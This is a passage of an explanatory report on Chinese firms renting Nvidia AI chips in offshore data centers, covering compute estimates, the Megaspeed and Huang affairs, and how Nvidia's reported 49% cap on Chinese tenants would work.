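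Jensen Huang's affair with Alice Huang might have influenced who received chips. He resigned in November 2026 after admitting the affair, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. The Information reported that their ties had enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Reuters could not verify reports that Alice Huang helped arrange smuggling deals or had links to the Chinese government, and China denies the accusations.

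Huang told a Senate committee on December 3 that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, after it met resistance when trying to inspect some of the equipment, part of which was still in boxes. He said Nvidia's general counsel made the decision and told him afterwards, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Huang could not say whether Nvidia had reported its concerns to the Commerce Department.

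Speedmatrix's order for GB300 modules from Aivres, a server maker, is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-ship list. If the order went through, Aivres supplied a customer that Nvidia had rejected. Nvidia now says it is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

### Who calls it a backdoor?

In computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses the login. Journalists writing about chips use the word more loosely to mean an indirect way around a trade barrier. When the Tencent deal became public in December 2025, journalists mostly used the word "loophole". "Backdoor" became prominent during the Huang scandal, when the Journal used it in the headline of its investigation.

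On the same weekend, *Jensen Huang's affair will shut back-door trade of AI chips to China* (Sier, 2026), a column in the Australian Financial Review, called the Southeast Asian data centers one of the AI industry's most lucrative "back doors", so the Journal probably did not coin this use of the term. Sier blamed Washington's "patchy enforcement" of export controls, but that would explain the smuggling better than the renting, which the controls mostly did not forbid.

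Parekh objects that the word blurs this difference. He argues that the government allowed the rentals, and that a loophole two administrations left open is "a policy choice, not a crime". He points out that the Trump administration took 18 months to issue the restrictions it had promised in place of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Barron's report on Tencent includes a similar statement, that the export rules allow such clouds "by design".

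Officials knew about the rentals, and BIS had been trying to regulate them since January 2024, so the Biden administration did not simply choose to leave the route open, even if it acted late. That criticism fits the Trump administration better, but its officials disagreed with one another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of holding up measures against Megaspeed and tighter chip controls that several agencies, including his own, had wanted for months, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that Commerce "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end".

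Nvidia also contributed to the delay. Huang lobbied Trump to keep export controls loose, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help hold off Chinese rivals. He made that argument publicly and the rentals were legal, so "backdoor" is misleading if it implies that Nvidia had to deceive Washington to make them possible. Investigators in the US, Singapore and Malaysia are trying to find out whether some of Nvidia's partners deceived Washington or Nvidia.

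## How much computing power did the route supply, and what was it worth?

By 2026, Chinese companies were probably renting computing power abroad equivalent to about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The most detailed estimate is between 600,000 and 1.8 million, a wide range because operators rarely disclose their tenants.

Analysts state these totals in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so a B200, about 2.5 times as fast, counts as 2.5. The unit doesn't account for memory, which matters a great deal when a chip runs a trained model for users. Nvidia's H20, the weaker chip for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 but may do that job better than an H100.

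### Estimates of the rented chips

The one million figure comes from Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in spring 2026. Zakaria listed clusters abroad that Chinese companies reportedly use and estimated a size range for each. Zakaria then added ranges for other data centers in America, Europe and Asia, based on tender documents and news reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A computer repeatedly drew a random value from each range and calculated the total. The median total was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents.

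This method, a Monte Carlo simulation, shows how much the total varies if the ranges are right, but it can't test the ranges themselves. Zakaria ran a similar simulation for chips smuggled into China in 2025. News of a single case, involving executives of the server maker Supermicro, raised its median from 240,000 to 312,000. For rented chips, the largest uncertainty is the size of a cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses and the American company Oracle runs. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

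The deals with known chip counts cover only a small part of the total. Megaspeed's recorded orders come to about 97,000 H100-equivalents, if all of them went through, and Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. Together they make up 13% of ChinaTalk's median estimate of the total.

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated upper and lower limits on how much computing power Chinese companies rent. For the upper limit, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds left 16 million. Subtracting other unavailable chips, mainly those used by American AI developers, left about 9 million that anyone could rent. The lower limit, 670,000, is the sum of Chinese companies' rentals reported by journalists and in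 company documents. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit, since 9 million is far more than anyone has reported.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets around US sanctions through the clouds") cites a South China Morning Post forecast that remote access would reach about one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast dates from October, before Nvidia's cap and the US rule.

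*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together supply almost half of China's computing power. In the model in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, ending remote access, smuggling and licensed H200 sales would give America 12 times China's computing power in 2027, instead of 6 times. If the American total is the same in both cases, the three sources supply half of what Chinese companies would have without those restrictions. ChinaTalk's medians put the share from smuggled and rented chips at 52%.

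This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the analysts use many of the same sources. King and ChinaTalk both start from sales data compiled by the research group Epoch AI and rely on the same few press investigations. If reporters have missed a large cluster, all the estimates may be too low.

Several other numbers in this debate do not measure renting. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026) calculated that the H200 rule could allow exports of up to one million chips to China. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland under that policy. Epoch AI excludes both smuggled chips and rented offshore computing from its totals for Chinese companies.

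### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips through the supply chain, published a larger figure on November 12, 2026. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips "ultimately ended up in China". The figure comes from the firm's commercial model of where every AI chip goes, and it excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules.

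The 1.5-gigawatt figure is for chips inside China, so it can't serve as an estimate of offshore rental. Patel and colleagues connect it to "the vast smuggling of GPUs" and discuss remote access separately, as an arrangement in which the chips are not in China. The firm repeated the figure on December 4 in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), under a heading about smuggling.

Some of the supporting evidence is in public trade statistics. Taiwan records where an exported server goes next, while China records where an imported server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China.

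That gap alone is weak evidence because the same customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may ship. The prices are better evidence, since servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, not counting chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies rent remotely.

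Converting 1.5 gigawatts into a number of chips requires assuming which chips they are and which equipment the power figure includes. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts and a B200 about 1 kilowatt. Nvidia rates complete eight-chip servers at up to 10.2 kilowatts with H100s and 14.3 kilowatts with B200s, or 1.28 and 1.79 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and other losses might add 30%.

| What the 1.5 gigawatts include | If all are H100s | If all are B200s | The B200s in H100-equivalents |
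|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 2.1 million | 1.5 million | 3.8 million |
| Complete servers | 1.2 million | 840,000 | 2.1 million |
| Servers, cooling and losses | 900,000 | 650,000 | 1.6 million |

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* gives "up to 1.5 million" chips in its headline, which matches a calculation using one kilowatt per chip, with no power added for the rest of the server. Analysts usually quote the power of all the computing equipment in a data center, so the second row, roughly 840,000 to 1.2 million chips, is probably closest.

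Even that is much higher than other estimates of smuggling. ChinaTalk's median estimate through 2025 is 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counted allegations covering almost 300,000 by the end of that year, but doesn't treat that count as a maximum. Smuggling in 2026 could explain much of the difference. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion buys 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100-equivalents if they are B200s. Adding that to ChinaTalk's median gives about one million, just below the smallest total in the second row.

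The rented chips would draw a similar amount of power, so the two quantities are easy to confuse. Under the assumptions in the third row, ChinaTalk's median estimate for rented chips comes to about 1.7 gigawatts if all are H100s and just under 1 gigawatt if all are B200s.

It is unclear whether some chips belong in the rental total or the smuggling total. Grunewald cites reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia's auditors at first could not find about 50,000 of them. Those chips were available to rent if they were in a Malaysian warehouse, but count as smuggled if they were in China. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them.

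### How the rented chips compare with China's own

ChinaTalk's estimates for each source of China's computing power, in H100-equivalents, put renting first:

| Source | Median | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented or otherwise used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
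| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Based on these medians, renting added 56% to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. King's title page gives a larger increase, over 60% from a modest share of the US cloud, because she compares the rentals with a smaller Chinese total. The table may also overstate the computing power of the Chinese-made chips, because it uses their advertised speeds.

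Renting looks even more important when compared with one year of Chinese chip production. IFP's one million H200s would supply about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026, so domestic output for the year is equivalent to about 250,000 H200s, or the same number of H100s, since the two chips have the same 8-bit speed. ChinaTalk's median estimate for renting is about four times that output.

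In a second ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino checked the total by estimating how much computing China needs. Corvino calculated that serving users requires 237,000 H100-equivalents running nonstop, or 431,000 because deployed chips are busy only about 55% of the time. Corvino then added 128,000 for training and assumed that a fifth of all the chips China has acquired are in operation at any moment, which put China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

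Corvino's total closely matches Zakaria's, but its last step multiplies everything by five, based on an informed guess that the share in operation is 20%. If that share were 30%, the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. Corvino also seems to count some idle time twice. Dividing only the computing actually under way by 20% lowers the total to about 1.4 million.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies may rent some of this computing power, so the ownership figures may understate China's access.

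Comparing all data centers makes the gap look smaller. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts in China and expect 56 in the US at the end of 2026. Those totals include ordinary servers, so they are a poor guide to AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company has about 1.7 million chips. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, from May 2026, mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. ChinaTalk's numbers fit that estimate fairly well without the rented chips, but with them China has about 65% more computing power than OpenAI.

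### Which models did companies train abroad?

There is little public evidence linking individual models to the rented chips. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which makes Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, are among the largest known tenants. But a lease does not show whether a tenant trained models on the chips, or which ones.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency began mapping legal overseas chip rentals after Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, drew attention to them. Moonshot may also have used chips inside China, since Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents in which the company rents banned Nvidia servers there. Moonshot disputes the documents, and neither report establishes where it trained K3.

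Latency, the delay in sending data between China and the data center, probably wouldn't prevent Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large-scale training, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another rather than with computers in China. A ChinaTalk article suggests that it would, but one of the article's readers proposed a more plausible obstacle, China's restrictions on sending its users' data abroad. Those would rule out some training data, but not public text from the internet.

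Companies also have a strong reason to train on rented chips. Epoch AI concluded from 1,604 job postings that Chinese AI companies often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the main training of large models. For that training they mostly need Nvidia chips, whether old stock, smuggled or rented. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's December analysis, Chinese developers may respond to the US rule by moving training to China and serving users from abroad. That would be a change only if they had been doing much of their training abroad.

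No one has published how much of the rented chips' time goes to training and how much to serving. Based on Corvino's figures, training appears to take up a small part of it. All Chinese training is estimated to use 298 million H100-hours a year, while a million rented H100s could supply almost 9 billion. Even if all that training took place abroad, it would use about 3% of that capacity.

Training probably took up a larger share of the rented capacity than Corvino estimated, because the estimate starts from DeepSeek V3, a 2024 model, and developers have used more computing for each new generation. But even ten times as much training would fill only a third of the capacity. Apex's main agreement with Megaspeed was also to run until March 2028, while a training run lasts weeks or months, so a tenant has plenty of time left to serve users or run experiments. Even if serving users took up more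 of the hours, renting probably mattered most for training, where Chinese chips are a poor substitute.

Chinese models also run on American chips that no Chinese company rents. Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American cloud infrastructure helps them spread. An estimate of offshore rental should exclude the chips an American company uses to run Qwen for its own customers, because no Chinese company is renting them.

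### What the price of a B300 shows

The Financial Times report on Nvidia's cap put the price of a B300 system in October 2026 at about $600,000 on the international market and about $2.8 million in China, where buyers can get one only on the black market. The Chinese price was 4.7 times as high.

*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) calls the system a rack, but it is almost certainly a server with eight chips. A full rack of 72 similar chips cost Megaspeed $3.2 million even in 2025. At eight chips per server, the prices work out to $75,000 per chip abroad and $350,000 in China.

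Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, sees the markup as the reason buyers are willing to take risks. The markup shows that some buyers in China would pay far more than the world price, and that renting could be much cheaper. Spread over four years of constant use, a chip's purchase price comes to $2.14 per hour abroad and $9.99 in China, before electricity and other costs. Tencent reportedly pays Datasection at least $80,000 per chip, a little more than the chip's price abroad.

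Multiplying the $275,000 markup by the 410,000 B200s that would make up ChinaTalk's median gives $113 billion, which overstates what renting was worth to China as a whole. The black-market price reflects a small supply and the needs of the most eager buyers, and nobody could have sold another 410,000 chips in China at $350,000 each. Part of the price also pays smugglers for the risk of going to prison or losing the goods.

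Renting may have been an imperfect substitute for buying, since a company that could easily rent a B300 in Malaysia had little reason to pay $2.8 million for one at home. The buyers must have been unable or unwilling to rent. Some may have had data they could not legally send abroad, or may have feared that Washington would cut off their access. Others may have been too small to reserve a cluster.

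The two markets moved in opposite directions in November. Sellers in China advertised servers for up to $3.4 million (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*, 2026), while rental prices elsewhere fell (Stan, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, 2026).

The cost of the hardware is a more useful measure of the size of the business. At Megaspeed's price of about $30,500 per H100, the chips and servers needed to supply ChinaTalk's median estimate of rented computing would cost $31 billion. The total is almost the same for B300s at the October price, counting each as 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk's full range implies a cost of roughly $18 billion to $55 billion, excluding land, buildings and electricity. Most of that money went to Nvidia and the server makers when the operators bought the machines. The operators have to earn it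 back from their tenants over several years.

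## What did Nvidia tell its cloud partners in November 2026?

On November 3, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told data center operators to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, which leaves at most 49% for Chinese ones. The newspaper cited five people familiar with the matter. It reported that Nvidia was trying to limit offshore rental this way. Nvidia does not run the data centers that Chinese companies rent, but it has power over the operators because it can decide which of them get its chips. According to Stan, Nvidia had never imposed such a restriction before.

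Nvidia's sales force and regional teams reportedly passed on the instruction by word of mouth. No written version is public, so outsiders know the terms only through the newspaper's sources. Many other outlets covered the cap, but they mostly summarized the same report, so their coverage doesn't make it more certain.

### What the cap covers

The cap applies to Nvidia's customers worldwide, not only to Asian data centers that serve Chinese companies, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026) ("Nvidia limits cloud providers' work with China"). It would cover Oracle, which, according to the same article, agreed to rent 100,000 advanced chips to Tencent. Oracle has many other customers, so the cap is much easier for it to meet than for a small neocloud in Johor with one large Chinese tenant.

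Accounts differ on what the 51% measures. Stan describes it as a share of services, Udinmwen as a share of revenue, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* as a share of an operator's overall business. The difference matters for a general cloud company, which also earns money from storage and ordinary servers. If those sales count, it could rent most of its AI chips to Chinese companies and still comply.

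It is also unclear which customers count as Chinese, because nobody has reported which test Nvidia uses. US regulators look at a company's ultimate parent. If Nvidia goes by the place of registration instead, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex, Megaspeed's main known customer, would count toward an operator's 51% non-Chinese share. Tencent reportedly deals with Datasection through a third party, and if that company isn't Chinese, Datasection might be able to report a non-Chinese customer.

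The cap covers only new contracts, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language summary (2026) of the Financial Times report, so ByteDance could keep the 36,000 chips that ServerNews says it rents from Aolani. If Aolani wants to buy more chips from Nvidia, the cap's effect depends on whether the old lease counts toward its Chinese share. If it does, Aolani may first have to find a lot of non-Chinese business. If only new business counts, it could rent almost half of the additional chips to ByteDance as well.

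Tom's Hardware notes that operators will have to track their Chinese share. No one has reported how Nvidia would check their figures, or what it would do to an operator that exceeded the limit. It could refuse to sell that operator more chips, as Huang says it did with Megaspeed in 2025. That would seriously hurt a growing neocloud but have little effect on an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

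### Did Nvidia confirm the report?

When the news agency AFP asked Nvidia about the cap, the company neither confirmed nor denied it. "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide," it replied, according to Stan. In a longer statement reported by ServerNews, a spokesperson argued that American developers of models and applications need data centers built on American chips to compete abroad. The spokesperson added that US policy encourages cloud companies around the world to use American infrastructure, and that this strengthens the country's influence and creates jobs at home.

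This argument supports selling chips to foreign clouds, but it does not explain why Nvidia would limit whom those clouds serve. If anything, it counts against the cap, since a Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia is also paying for American infrastructure. Huang had taken a similar position shortly before, saying that Nvidia must work with Chinese AI companies, according to an October 15 Sputnik headline.

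No confirmation has surfaced since. Nvidia reported its quarterly results on November 17, but the main points of the earnings call listed in Eastmoney's Chinese transcript (2026) do not include the cap. The board announced a new committee that day to oversee national security and export controls.

Huang had another opportunity to mention the cap on December 3, when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) lists measures Nvidia takes to comply with export controls, including a team that vets potential sales, two new senior posts and a technology called Fleet Intelligence, which is meant to detect smuggled chips. The cap is not on the list. At the hearing, Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. When the Financial Times reported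 the cap, US law set no limit on an operator's share of Chinese customers, so Nvidia did not need the cap to comply.

The report is probably right that Nvidia's staff gave such an instruction. Five people described it, and a company of Nvidia's size would have had good reason to deny a false story about its dealings with customers. But operators may not all have heard the same terms. The rule was spoken, so sales teams in different countries may have explained it differently, some as a firm condition and others as a target.

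### How operators and Beijing reacted

One Singapore company in the business told the Financial Times that operators would struggle to comply because it is hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. The company said the rule would "definitely hurt business" if Nvidia enforced it strictly, which suggests that the company did not yet know whether Nvidia would.

The complaint seems to conflict with what Nvidia told investors two weeks later. On the November 17 call, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia chips were running at full capacity at every large cloud company and neocloud it served. Rental prices for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch, and customers renewing leases on older H100s were paying up to twice the original price. In that market, an operator should be able to replace a Chinese tenant easily.

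Both accounts could be true if Chinese tenants were filling the Asian data centers. Demand from an American developer doesn't help a neocloud in Johor much if the developer wants its chips in Texas. B300 rents fell later in November, when Asian data centers went looking for American customers, which supports the Singapore company's account. But by then the operators faced the new US rule as well as the cap.

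Beijing responded mildly. Asked about the report, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of it, Stan writes, but that Beijing wanted everyone involved to treat companies in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" way, whatever their nationality. The cap is discriminatory because it applies only to Chinese customers, but Mao did not threaten any response. China was itself keeping foreign AI chips out of state-funded data centers, which would have made a stronger protest awkward.

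### Why might Nvidia have done it?

Nvidia has not acknowledged the cap or explained it, so any account of its motives is an inference from timing and circumstances.

Nvidia may have wanted to prevent a US rule on remote access, or to get a milder one. Officials had been working on such restrictions for a long time, and the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January. The Commerce Department announced its rule on November 16 (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*), only 13 days after the Financial Times story. A voluntary limit would have let Nvidia argue that the industry could regulate itself, and a 49% limit would have preserved much of the business.

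But a company that makes a concession to regulators usually wants them to know about it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and would not confirm the cap when a reporter asked. It may have told officials privately, but nobody has reported that it did. The cap and the rule may also have come close together partly by coincidence. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) describes the rule as coming in the aftermath of Huang's resignation, which came nine days after the Financial Times report. If the scandal over his affair hastened the rule, Nvidia could not have counted on that timing when it introduced the cap.

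Nvidia may instead have been preparing its customers for the rule. An operator that gets nearly all its income from one Chinese tenant could collapse if Washington forbids the lease, while one with other tenants would probably survive. This would explain why Nvidia left existing contracts alone, since operators need time to find new customers, and why it saw no need to publicize the cap.

There is somewhat better evidence that Nvidia was responding to scrutiny of its business with China. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren invited Huang to testify about export controls and that business. He declined and offered a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. The pressure came from both parties. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony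 Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, as saying that members had for several months raised concerns about smuggling, intermediaries and "remote access workarounds".

Nvidia had already begun to screen its customers more strictly. ServerNews reports that Nvidia drew up a "white list" of companies that had passed its checks against resale to China, and that the number of its Asian customers fell by more than half. According to ServerNews, this reduced smuggling and led Chinese companies to look for more chips to rent. A limit on renting would have been a natural next step.

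The cap could also help Nvidia spot front companies. If a Chinese company secretly sets up an operator to buy chips for it, that operator will probably have few other customers. Requiring 51% of sales to go to others would expose many such arrangements without Nvidia having to trace their ownership. This would explain why Nvidia chose a majority as its threshold, but the newspaper doesn't report any of its sources giving that reason.

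A third possibility is that Nvidia wanted scarce chips to go to other buyers. Huang told the Senate that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The cap doesn't reserve chips for Americans, since an operator could fill the other 51% with Japanese or Indian customers. But if the Singapore company is right about where non-Chinese demand is, operators that can't meet the cap will buy fewer chips, and many of the chips they don't buy will go to the United States.

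On the November call, however, Nvidia told investors that it charges all customers the same price and gives priority to those with a finished data center and the money to pay. It did not mention the nationality of their tenants. So there is little direct evidence that Nvidia designed the cap to redistribute chips.

Scarcity helps explain why Nvidia could accept the cap. When demand exceeds supply, if Nvidia refuses to sell a chip to one operator, it can sell it to another. Offshore rental is also a modest part of its business. By ChinaTalk's median estimate, the hardware behind the rentals cost about $31 billion. Operators bought that hardware over several years, whereas Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centers in a single quarter.

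Nvidia also had its own money at risk. It told investors that its guarantees totaled $118 billion, and that some would oblige it to support neoclouds under certain conditions. If a neocloud with such a guarantee lost its only large tenant because of a US rule, Nvidia might have to pay. Limiting each neocloud's dependence on Chinese customers would reduce that risk, although Nvidia has not disclosed whether any guarantees cover neoclouds that rent to Chinese companies.

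Operators soon faced a stricter limit than the 49% cap. On November 26, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cited a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia's chips were refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese customers.

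## Why does a 49% cap narrow the route without closing it?

Nvidia's cap is a ratio: an operator may rent at most 49 chips to Chinese customers for every 51 it rents to others. An operator that rents 1,000 chips to Japanese and Indian companies can therefore rent about 960 to Alibaba, and one that rents them 100,000 can rent Alibaba about 96,000. The cap doesn't limit how many chips Chinese companies can use in total, because any operator can rent them more by finding more non-Chinese customers. Reports disagree on whether the ratio applies to services, revenue or chips, but the arithmetic is easiest to follow in chips.

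### A neocloud that depends on Chinese tenants

A hypothetical neocloud in Johor owns 10,000 chips and rents 8,000 of them to Chinese companies. It buys another 10,000 and rents 4,900 of those to Chinese companies, the most the cap allows, and 5,100 to others. If the cap covers only new contracts, as the Financial Times reported, the neocloud has complied. The share of its chips rented to Chinese companies has fallen from 80% to 64.5%, but the number has risen 61%, to 12,900.

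If the neocloud kept growing this way, the share would keep falling, but very slowly. The neocloud would have to add 300,000 chips to bring the share down to 50%.

The cap would be much harder to meet if it covered old leases too. To keep 8,000 chips rented to Chinese companies, the neocloud would need to rent about 8,300 to others, or 6,300 more than it does now. If it couldn't get more chips, it would have to move 3,100 of those 8,000 from Chinese companies to other customers.

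| The invented neocloud | Chips rented to Chinese companies | Chips rented to others | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Adds 10,000 chips, cap covers new contracts only | 12,900 | 7,100 | 64.5% |
| Adds 10,000 chips, cap covers all chips | 9,800 | 10,200 | 49% |
| Adds no chips, cap covers all chips | 4,900 | 5,100 | 49% |

CNBC described something closer to the stricter version. According to Stan's summary of its report, Nvidia had said it would not sell to customers that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies. An operator that rents 80% of its GPUs to Chinese companies could not lower that share by buying more chips for other customers, because Nvidia would not sell it any. The operator would first have to replace some of its Chinese tenants.

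Some real neoclouds are about as dependent as the invented one. *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that ByteDance accounted for nearly 75% of the 2025 sales of Nscale, a British neocloud. If the cap covered all of Nscale's sales and ByteDance kept buying as much, Nscale would have to more than triple its sales to other customers.

### Large clouds have room to spare

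A hypothetical general cloud company with 100,000 chips might rent 2,000 of them, or 2%, to Chinese companies. It could rent them 49,000 and stay within the cap, if it had enough chips free. Or it could keep all its other customers and buy about 92,000 more chips for Chinese ones. The cap would hardly affect this company unless it wanted to become one of the largest suppliers of computing power to China.

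Oracle may already be one of those suppliers. Dina writes that Tencent's lease covers about 100,000 chips in several Oracle data centers in Southeast Asia, for about $7 billion over five years. If the chips are Nvidia's and Tencent is Oracle's only Chinese customer, Oracle needs to rent about 104,000 chips to other companies to stay within the cap. It very probably rents out that many, since it is one of the five American companies that together own most of the world's AI computing power.

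Across the whole market, the cap leaves far more room than Chinese companies have been using. King's upper limit for the computing power available to rent at the end of 2025 was about 9 million H100-equivalents, and 49% of that is 4.4 million. ChinaTalk's median estimate of what Chinese companies rent is about one million. Even if King's figure is twice the true one, Chinese companies could double their rentals without breaching a 49% limit, as long as they spread those rentals across enough operators.

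A Chinese company that a neocloud turns away can therefore try a general cloud company, and some of these have long been open to the business. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure offered to rent Nvidia chips outside China to Chinese companies, including AI startups.

Price need not be an obstacle, at least for the largest tenants. Tencent's lease works out to about $1.60 per chip per hour, assuming constant availability. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, puts the price 43% below standard H100 rental rates, even though rents were rising.

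Tencent is reportedly paying Oracle about 30% upfront. Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, notes that this roughly $2.1 billion would help Oracle pay for the data centers. Oracle had been spending more cash than it brought in for several quarters. A small Chinese developer that rents 500 chips from a neocloud can't offer anything comparable, so a large cloud company may be less willing to take it as a customer.

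Scarce capacity and possible pressure from Washington would also limit a shift to the large clouds. They had few idle chips in November, judging by what Nvidia told investors that month, and American AI developers had already reserved much of their capacity. The biggest clouds are also American, so Washington can put pressure on them more easily than on a company in Johor.

Investors and suppliers may be a further obstacle. Nanos and colleagues wrote in December that both were slowing China-related business. They were describing the mood after Huang's resignation and the US rule, so their remark is weak evidence of what the cap alone would have done. But a general cloud company that wanted to take over a neocloud's Chinese tenants would have had little time to do it.

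The cap also applies only to Nvidia's customers. Neither Oracle nor Tencent has disclosed who made the chips in their deal, and Patrizio notes that Oracle also rents out chips from AMD, Nvidia's competitor. US export controls cover AMD's advanced chips too, but AMD has no reason to turn a customer away because of Nvidia's instruction. An operator could keep its Nvidia chips for non-Chinese customers and buy AMD chips for Chinese ones, although it might still exceed the cap if Nvidia counts all of the operator's revenue.

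### A share of what?

The number of chips an operator can rent to Chinese companies can depend heavily on whether the cap applies to services, revenue or chips. Suppose an operator charges its Chinese tenants 43% less than its other customers, the same discount that Downing estimates for Tencent. If the cap applies to revenue, the operator can rent about 63% of its chips to Chinese companies, because those chips bring in only 49% of its revenue. Large tenants usually get discounts, and the largest tenants of many Asian neoclouds are Chinese, so this could happen without anyone trying to get around the cap.

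If the cap counts chips, as CNBC's wording implies, it would prevent that but leave a different gap. An operator with 4,900 B300s and 5,100 H100s could rent all the B300s to Chinese companies and the H100s to others. Since a B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the Chinese companies would get 71% of the computing power from 49% of the chips. BIS avoids this problem in its own rules by scoring each chip's performance.

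"Services" is the vaguest of the three. It could mean revenue, hours of use or contracted capacity. If it includes everything an operator sells, general cloud companies benefit far more than neoclouds, which have little besides AI chips to count toward the 51%.

Nobody has reported whether Nvidia applies the percentage to each data center or to the whole company, either. If it applies to the whole company, an operator could fill a data center in Johor entirely with Chinese tenants and offset them with American tenants in Texas. A neocloud over the cap could even comply by merging with another. If it rents 8,000 chips to Chinese companies and 2,000 to others, and merges with a neocloud that has 6,400 chips and no Chinese tenants, the Chinese share falls from 80% to just under 49% without any tenant moving.

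If Nvidia instead applies the percentage to each site, the cap becomes far stricter for everyone, including Oracle. The 100,000 chips for Tencent are in Southeast Asia, and Oracle would need to rent at least as many to non-Chinese customers in the same buildings. Applying the cap to each lease makes little sense, because a lease usually has one customer, who is either Chinese or not. Nvidia could more easily apply it to each batch of chips it sells, which would let existing Chinese tenants stay while restricting the use of new chips.

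### Who counts as Chinese?

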